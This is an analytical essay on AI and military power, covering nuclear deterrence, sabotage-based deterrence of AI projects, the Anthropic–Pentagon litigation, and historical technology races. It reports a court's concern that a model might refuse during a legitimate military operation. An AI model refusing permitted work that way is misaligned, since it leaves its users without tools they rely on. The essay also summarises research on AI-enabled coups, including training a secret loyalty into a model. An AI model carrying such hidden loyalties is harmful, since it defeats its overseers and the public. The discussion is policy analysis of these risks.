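AI could help missile defences predict flight paths faster and tell warheads from decoys. But a model needs many recordings of decoys in flight to learn the difference, and the rival decides when to test them and who can observe. The rival could also fly misleading tests so that the defender trains its model on false examples. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences.

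Pimpale makes the strongest case that AI could still change the outcome, based on cost. Today an attacker can add missiles more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the contest. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as the satellites for finding submarines and trucks.

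His figures don't quite support this. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the rival could still add decoys that cost much less.

The tenfold cut is itself ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, where research and development take 28–48 per cent of spending and administration takes 21–22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the spending goes on making and launching the rockets, including materials and manual work. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove between two thirds and four fifths of those costs.

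### Disabling command systems

A state could try to stop its rival's order to fire missiles rather than attack the missiles themselves. The American command system includes more than 150 parts, from infrared satellites and radars to bunkers and aircraft. AI might help locate mobile command posts, but it is little help against a bunker 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon.

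Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible route and also the hardest to assess. A lead in frontier models would matter more here than a lead in combat data, since models like Mythos Preview can already build attacks on ordinary software. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of the rival's secret networks, which would require keeping spies or malware inside them for a long time. If the rival discovered them, it could think a nuclear war was starting. The attacker could rehearse only on a copy of the networks, and the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of them.

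Defenders use several separate networks with different software and frequencies, and they can search for flaws with AI of their own. Some have also prepared for a total loss of communications. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a warning system outright but might cause confusion and delay. A few minutes of delay would help only an attacker that had also found the missile-carrying submarines and trucks.

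The attacker has to do all of this at the same time. If it had a 90 per cent chance of success against the submarine force, and the same chance against the trucks and against the silos, its chance of succeeding against all three would be about 73 per cent, assuming the three outcomes are independent. On the public evidence, I think the fifth premise is false for Russia and China today. It is more plausible for a country like North Korea, and Lieber and Press expect the strongest nuclear powers to keep their forces safe while weaker ones struggle to do so. Even so, Ludvik points out that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it has ended in a disarming strike.

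The main uncertainty is how fast the leader could advance. Stefanick and Sanchez consider a period of decades, during which both sides improve. If AI research began to compound, the leader might make decades of progress in sensors within a few years, and Lalwani accepts that such a jump could change the answer. The leader would still have to build and deploy its satellites, drones and interceptors, and its rival would see this and have strong reason to react.

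### The danger of an expected advantage

A rival might react before the advantage exists. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this possibility makes the case for an AI race self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require undermining nuclear deterrence, so if they are right, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence and to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. They might choose cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited.

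Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without a serious risk of such a war only if its rivals fail to understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can still win. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the last condition, a growing American lead is more dangerous than a narrow one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also count preventive war among the main risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans in every mental field. They think such a war is most likely if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. They also doubt that the winner could dominate anyone, so a race may risk war without leading to dominance.

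Both papers dispute the idea that rivals have no choice but to race. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. In the table, the first column of numbers is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of the pro-racing view, and the second column swaps the two highest values from the first.

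| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above two thirds. With these numbers, a state that is 60 per cent sure of its rival's restraint will race even though it would prefer that neither did.

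Inspections could raise q. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about them because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful in 2026 because the Pentagon's frontier models are commercial products. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, though that depends partly on how bad they think losing the race safely would be.

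*The Manhattan Trap* assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. If that is false, there is less reason to race or to start a preventive war. But governments act on what they believe, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments may come to fear a decisive American advantage, and may be tempted into preventive conflict, even while it remains deeply uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

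Milder reactions are dangerous too. Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. If these changes raised the chance of an accidental nuclear war from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the risk over ten years would rise from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this fear into a source of stability through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with a cyberattack and go as far as a limited strike on a data centre. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems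 develops the next generation without human researchers.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which would justify sabotage. A state may not see the decisive step in a rival's project, or the rival may be unable to prove who sabotaged it.

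Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these objections treat MAIM as a threat of retaliation, when it is a threat of preemption. A state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival has tried to find it.

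I think they are right about attribution, but the trigger is a bigger problem than they acknowledge. If AI's share of a laboratory's research rises by a few points each month, no single month marks the start of a recursion. Outsiders would also struggle to measure that share. Satellite images can help them estimate a data centre's computing power but cannot show what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues more generally that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

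States may also have little time to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption, that states can detect and stop dangerous progress before it goes too far. Its author, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit if necessary.

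Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised an objection about incentives, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage loses the same project. So it may as well try. Suppose sabotage works with probability r, success would be worth W, and the attempt brings extra costs E, such as bunkers for data centres and the risk of war. The threat deters only if

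E > (1 − r) · W.

If sabotage works nine times out of ten, E must be more than a tenth of the value of success, which supporters of a race consider enormous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project is expensive and slows it down, and that a state that persisted would reveal its intentions and face harsher measures. They also think MAIM could be useful even if it only delayed a project or steered it towards safer methods.

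Those harsher measures carry their own nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be more provocative still. The American nuclear weapons that deter an invasion could therefore also deter China from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race would create pressure for preventive attacks with or without their proposal, and that agreed limits, inspections and small early steps would make such attacks less likely. That is reasonable if the states agree on those limits and inspections, but without an agreement, a small act of sabotage could look like the start of a larger attack.

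A state that fears a rival's lead can also protect its own arsenal. More decoys, quieter submarines and a spare communications network would make a first strike harder without an attack on anyone's data centres. Pimpale doubts that this would work for long against a leader whose costs keep falling, but it would gain time. A government confident that it could retaliate after a first strike also has less reason to attack a rival's AI project.

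## Concentration of control in few states, firms and hands

A lead in AI is unlikely to let one state overpower Russia or China while their nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, but it could concentrate power in a few states, companies and people. Most governments depend on models from two countries. A few companies own those models and the software that carries military data. Within a government, AI could let a small group use force that once required the cooperation of thousands. If many armies use the same models and data, one flaw can disable all their systems at once.

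### Dependence on foreign suppliers

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, to push Kyiv towards negotiations. It also suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images that the company Maxar supplied through an American government programme. Ukraine had built its planning around these services and could not replace them in that time.

A frontier model that runs in an American data centre gives its supplier the same leverage. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, foreign governments needed the San Francisco company's permission to use the best available tool for finding software flaws.

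Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose two measures of this dependence: the share of a country's AI computing power that it controls itself, and the share of its frontier models that are its own. A country that runs American models in large data centres at home might score 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second. They compare this position to that of an air force that flies from another country's airfields, which is strong until the owner closes them. Their model is conceptual and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much harm the dependence does. It does show that independence has its own weaknesses, because a national AI programme needs chips, electricity and water in a few large buildings that an enemy can attack. Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

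Open-weight models are the best protection for a government that fears losing access to foreign models. Once it has downloaded the weights, it can run them on its own computers whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only about four months. They are good enough for summarising reports, but the lag matters more in defending networks, where an attacker with the newer model may find flaws first. The government also needs enough chips to run many copies.

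### Palantir as the connecting layer

Palantir does not make a frontier model. It sells the software that connects an army's databases, sensors and models, and this position may be harder to challenge than a model-maker's. To connect 40 separate systems directly to one another, an army would need

40 · 39 / 2 = 780

links. With a central platform it needs only 40. But an army that wants to replace the platform has to rebuild all 40 links and retrain its staff, perhaps in the middle of a war.

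Palantir supplies software to the United States, NATO and Ukraine at the same time. It provides the Maven Smart System to the US military, and in August 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts into one Palantir agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. NATO bought a version of Maven the same year. Ukraine has used Palantir's software since 2022, and the company helped build the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers train models to recognise Russian drones.

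Ukraine's rules stop partners from copying its footage, but can hardly stop a supplier from learning from the war. Palantir's engineers can see which functions officers use under fire and which ones fail, then improve the product the company sells to other armies. Ukraine may not mind, since most of those armies are its partners. A competitor without a customer at war cannot get the same experience. The laws of war offer little help because they mostly regulate how armies fight and treat people, and barely cover who may profit from combat records.

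Palantir's power seems to have limits. The company says its customers own and control their data, and its software can run on their servers. Ukraine also built its own system, DELTA. Governments provide much of Palantir's revenue, so a threat to cut one off would alarm the others.

Other technology companies have made such decisions, though. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to the waters off Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale. Many people who objected to the first decision welcomed the second, so their support for a company's veto probably depends on which military use it blocks.

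### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two such limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers most of the dispute's history.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

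In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

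In a January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national security, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

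Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a statement reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the company called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated it as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The day after that, the United States attacked Iran, and Central Command used Claude in the campaign.

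Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. In a four-page supporting memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

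### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained", whereas a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

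| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

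In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to square with the government's behaviour, because agencies were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

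The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can be a risk without any bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same events.

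Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

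On the technical question, Lin found that Anthropic can do nothing to a model after delivery, because the weights are fixed and Anthropic can't reach them, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the military cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

Both points are right, and the second matters more than it may seem. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model that the Pentagon froze for a year would fall behind new ones by a factor of

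2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

Refusing updates therefore has serious drawbacks. But this is a reason to test updates carefully, as the Pentagon already does, and it applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to make a model a supply-chain risk, Google's and OpenAI's models are supply-chain risks too.

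Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, so at the start of December the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

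The Pentagon has meanwhile found replacements for Claude. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about seven months after Trump's order and a month later than planned. So the Pentagon could replace even a model in use during a war, though not quickly. It could do so only because three other American companies had models of similar quality, and Denmark or Japan would not have had that many domestic alternatives.

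### Should a supplier or a government set the limits?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, and worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what their tools will do.

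Two incidents made this worry more concrete. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court record contains no sign that the company tried to stop it.

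Anthropic's defenders can answer that a supplier knows its product's defects. If an aircraft manufacturer says a wing will fail above a certain speed, the air force does not usually accuse it of seizing command. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic objected mainly that Claude was unreliable. It works less well for surveillance, because Claude might be very good at it and the objection is partly moral and partly that the law is out of date.

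Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, rejects the charge that Anthropic's refusal was anti-democratic. A seller who states its terms in advance leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. But the designation punished the seller for its terms. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

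The government therefore has the better case on who should make military decisions, but not on whether Anthropic may refuse to take part. Neither is a good permanent source of limits. Anthropic could change its mind under a new chief executive or if its finances worsened, and "any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon only as much as the law does. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

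### Force that needs fewer people

Anthropic's two bans concern jobs in which people have often obstructed rulers. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. The constitutional court later gave part of the credit to the soldiers' passivity.

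Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten commanders, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

If software replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Surveillance requires cooperation too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. The same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million officers, any of whom could leak or resign. AI could do much of these officers' listening and reading.

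*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which would spread to every system built on it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the best models and use them to plan a coup, break into networks and design weapons. The last two routes would be open to a company's executives as well as to a president.

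One reason for scepticism is that a coup using machines in place of soldiers still seems far off. People still flew most of the drones over Ukraine in July 2026, and no army has handed its infantry's work to machines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations take decades to adopt powerful technologies, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They were not writing about coups, but slow adoption would give legislatures and courts time to respond. A usurper would also need people to run power stations, collect taxes and treat the new government as legitimate.

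Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting one another. If that is right, a plotter could seize power with an only partly automated army, because enough loyal drones around the capital on the first night might persuade everyone else that the plotter had already won.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to search for hidden loyalties. A model that refuses illegal orders protects against a coup, but in the Anthropic dispute the D.C. Circuit's majority feared such a refusal during a legitimate operation. An "all lawful uses" clause does not authorise a coup, but in the first hours of a crisis the people giving an order may also be the ones who declare it lawful.

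### When many systems share a flaw

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines, hospitals and emergency services. No attacker was involved. Each customer had made a sensible decision, separately, to buy the same good product.

Armies that train on the same footage or adapt the same open-weight model take a similar risk. The table compares two ways of equipping 1,000 drones when a new Russian paint scheme has a 10 per cent chance of defeating any given detector. Either all the drones use the same detector, or they are split into groups of 200 that use five different detectors, which are assumed to fail independently.

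| | One shared detector | Five separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones defeated | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that some drones fail | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10% | 0.001% |

Variety in a drone fleet makes small failures more common and total failure very rare, without reducing the average loss. Most commanders would accept that. The enemy also has less to gain from studying a captured drone if it reveals the weakness of only a fifth of the fleet.

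Detectors from five brands may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Detectors trained on the same labelled frames would presumably make even more similar mistakes, because they would learn the same annotators' errors.

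Countries also benefit from sharing data, because a common archive is larger and better checked than any a small country could build, and everyone can correct an error once somebody finds it. A Danish detector trained only on Danish data would be independent but probably much worse. The sensible compromise is to share data but keep different sensors, training methods and test sets.

### Remedies that pull in different directions

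Buying from several suppliers protects a government well against the threat of withdrawal, but it also undermines any limit that depends on a supplier's refusal. If four companies can do the job and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of insisting on a ban, the chance that all four will insist is only about 6 per cent, and the government needs just one that doesn't. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic's two bans.

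A government can also design its systems so that it can replace any model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) notes that a supplier can influence an army without giving an order, for example by updating a model so that it refuses new kinds of request, or because officers get used to what the model will and won't do. It argues that the state should own the software around the model, which chooses a model for each task, records what it did and requires a human to approve any action. Its test for a buyer is whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. This is good engineering, but the paper promotes its authors' own framework and reports no trial of it. Whoever controls the surrounding software would also decide what is logged and who must approve actions.

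A government with its own model does not depend on an outside supplier. Few governments can afford to train a frontier model, but many could adapt open-weight models and run them on their own servers. This is probably the best protection available to a small democracy that fears being cut off. But if the leader of a large country wanted to escape legal limits, state ownership would remove one of the few outsiders able to refuse.

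Laws could bind both the company and the defence ministry. If a statute banned mass domestic surveillance with AI, or required a named officer to approve each lethal strike, Amodei and Hegseth would not have to negotiate that limit themselves. It would also make the meaning of "any lawful use" clearer. Such a law would be hard to enforce because much of this work is secret and judges are reluctant to intervene in wartime, as the D.C. Circuit was in April. Legislators would need inspectors who can see the logs and do not report to the people giving the orders.

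Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no small group have exclusive access to the best models. A legislature with the same models as the president could use them to search budgets and logs for signs of abuse. The American government took a step in this direction in August 2025, when Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches. Allies could share models in a similar way, with contracts that give smaller countries the right to keep running the versions they depend on. But wider access to a model that can break into computers lets more people misuse it and creates more copies for a rival to steal. Giving legislators and allies supervised access to such a model may be safer than giving them its weights.

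## Comparison with earlier technology races

The outcomes of several earlier technology races between states are known. They can be compared with the competition over combat data and frontier AI models by asking what was scarce, whether the leader could hide it or a rival could copy it, how soon rivals caught up, and what the leader gained in the meantime.

### The Dreadnought and Britain's own fleet

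In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship with turbine engines and ten very large guns instead of the usual mix of sizes. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two to three times that of an older battleship. Britain had built it in secret and with unprecedented speed, according to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006).

The dreadnought made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. Suppose Britain had 40 older battleships and Germany 20, and a dreadnought was worth 2.5 older ships. If each country then built ten dreadnoughts, Britain's lead would shrink from 2:1 to about 1.4:1 (the equivalent of 65 older ships to 45). Britain still had a good reason to go first, because other navies were close to the same idea. German naval yards had known of it since 1903, although they kept drawing older designs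 until late 1905.

Germany matched the new ships within three to five years. It had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran its navy, had obstructed turbine research. But its civilian industry was excellent. By 1910–11 even German companies without foreign partners could build modern turbines, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour.

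At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets. Britain had 28 dreadnoughts there and Germany had 16. Under Lanchester's model of attrition, each German ship would have needed to be about three times as effective as a British one, or (28/16)², for the fleets to be equal. Britain lost more ships and men, but the German fleet returned to port and the British blockade continued. Britain's shipbuilding capacity thus protected it for longer than the original dreadnought design did.

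### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials tried to buy up the world's uranium ore, but the ore turned out to be plentiful, as *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) notes. Enriched uranium and plutonium were much scarcer, and so was knowledge of which designs worked. After Hiroshima every government knew that a bomb was possible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it.

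American intelligence overestimated how long the US nuclear lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one less than two months later.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States less power over the Soviet Union than many Americans had expected. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost eleven months, and the Western allies supplied the city by air.

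This was partly because the threat was weaker than it looked. At the end of 1947 the United States had at most a few dozen bombs, and a large team needed about two days to assemble one. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. It was hard to believe that Truman would start an atomic war over access to Berlin. The monopoly may still have helped, since Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war.

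The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a difficult case for the argument about dominance, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear second-strike capability and the United States still did not dominate it. However, the monopoly lasted only four years, and the United States had few bombs. With twenty years and a thousand bombs, it might have gained far more power.

### Why stealth was hard to copy

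Gilli and Gilli compare the Dreadnought with the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. They argue that weapons have become so complex that a rival can no longer copy them quickly, even with stolen plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 today. The number of pairs of parts that could interfere with each other is

n(n − 1) / 2,

or about 125,000 for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but the engineers have to find the ones that do. On an early stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could spoil its invisibility to radar.

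Much of the knowledge needed is tacit, meaning people gain it from experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also spread over thousands of engineers, so a spy or a defector can deliver only a fraction of it. Even the United States could not easily make more F-22s after it stopped production in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force found that a restart would cost $10 billion.

China's J-20 stealth fighter took about twenty years to develop and entered service in 2017 with weaker engines than planned, even though China had a lot of help. The science behind stealth had been public since 1962, as Gilli and Gilli point out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999.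 Gilli and Gilli calculate that copying made the J-20 only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than the F-22. The prices they quote imply 16 to 30 per cent, which is still a modest saving.

China has since closed much of the gap. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and 300 by mid-2025, and was building 120 a year by late 2025. It calls the current version "technologically mature". The American lead looks much less secure than it did in 2019, though this evidence doesn't prove that the J-20 equals the F-22. China fielded its first stealth aircraft 34 years after the F-117 became operational in 1983. In that time the United States used stealth to bomb Iraq and Serbia with very few losses, but never used it against a nuclear power.

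Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objects in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, which made it easier to copy than stealth regardless of its age. He considers precision weapons a closer parallel, and China has mastered those better than stealth. He also argues that export controls exist because technical barriers alone don't stop copying. Gilli and Gilli replied in the same magazine that the growth in complexity matters more than the type of innovation.

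Precision weapons have spread widely. American aircraft dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1972 and used them effectively over Iraq in 1991. Russia now fits wings and guidance kits to old bombs and drops hundreds of them a week on Ukraine, from at least 60 kilometres away, according to RUSI.

Combat data and models are easier to copy than a fighter jet in that a thief with a model's weights needs only computers to run it, while a thief with the plans of a jet engine still has to build the engine. But an army also has to connect the model to its drones, radios and command posts, and test the whole system under jamming. Gilli and Gilli expect this kind of integration to require heavy investment and long trial and error.

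### A thousand nuclear tests against 45

Nuclear testing gave the United States a lead in data. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China, according to the Hoover Institution. Instruments recorded how fast each chain reaction grew and how much energy and radiation it released. Weapons designers now use these records to check their computer simulations. The American Security Project says no other country can match this store of scientific data.

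These data become outdated far more slowly than pictures of Russian trucks, because no enemy can change how plutonium behaves. Better computers have probably made the old results more useful, since more detailed simulations have to be checked against real explosions. But the people who understand the results retire. Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in its warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering that ability took ten years and more than $90 million.

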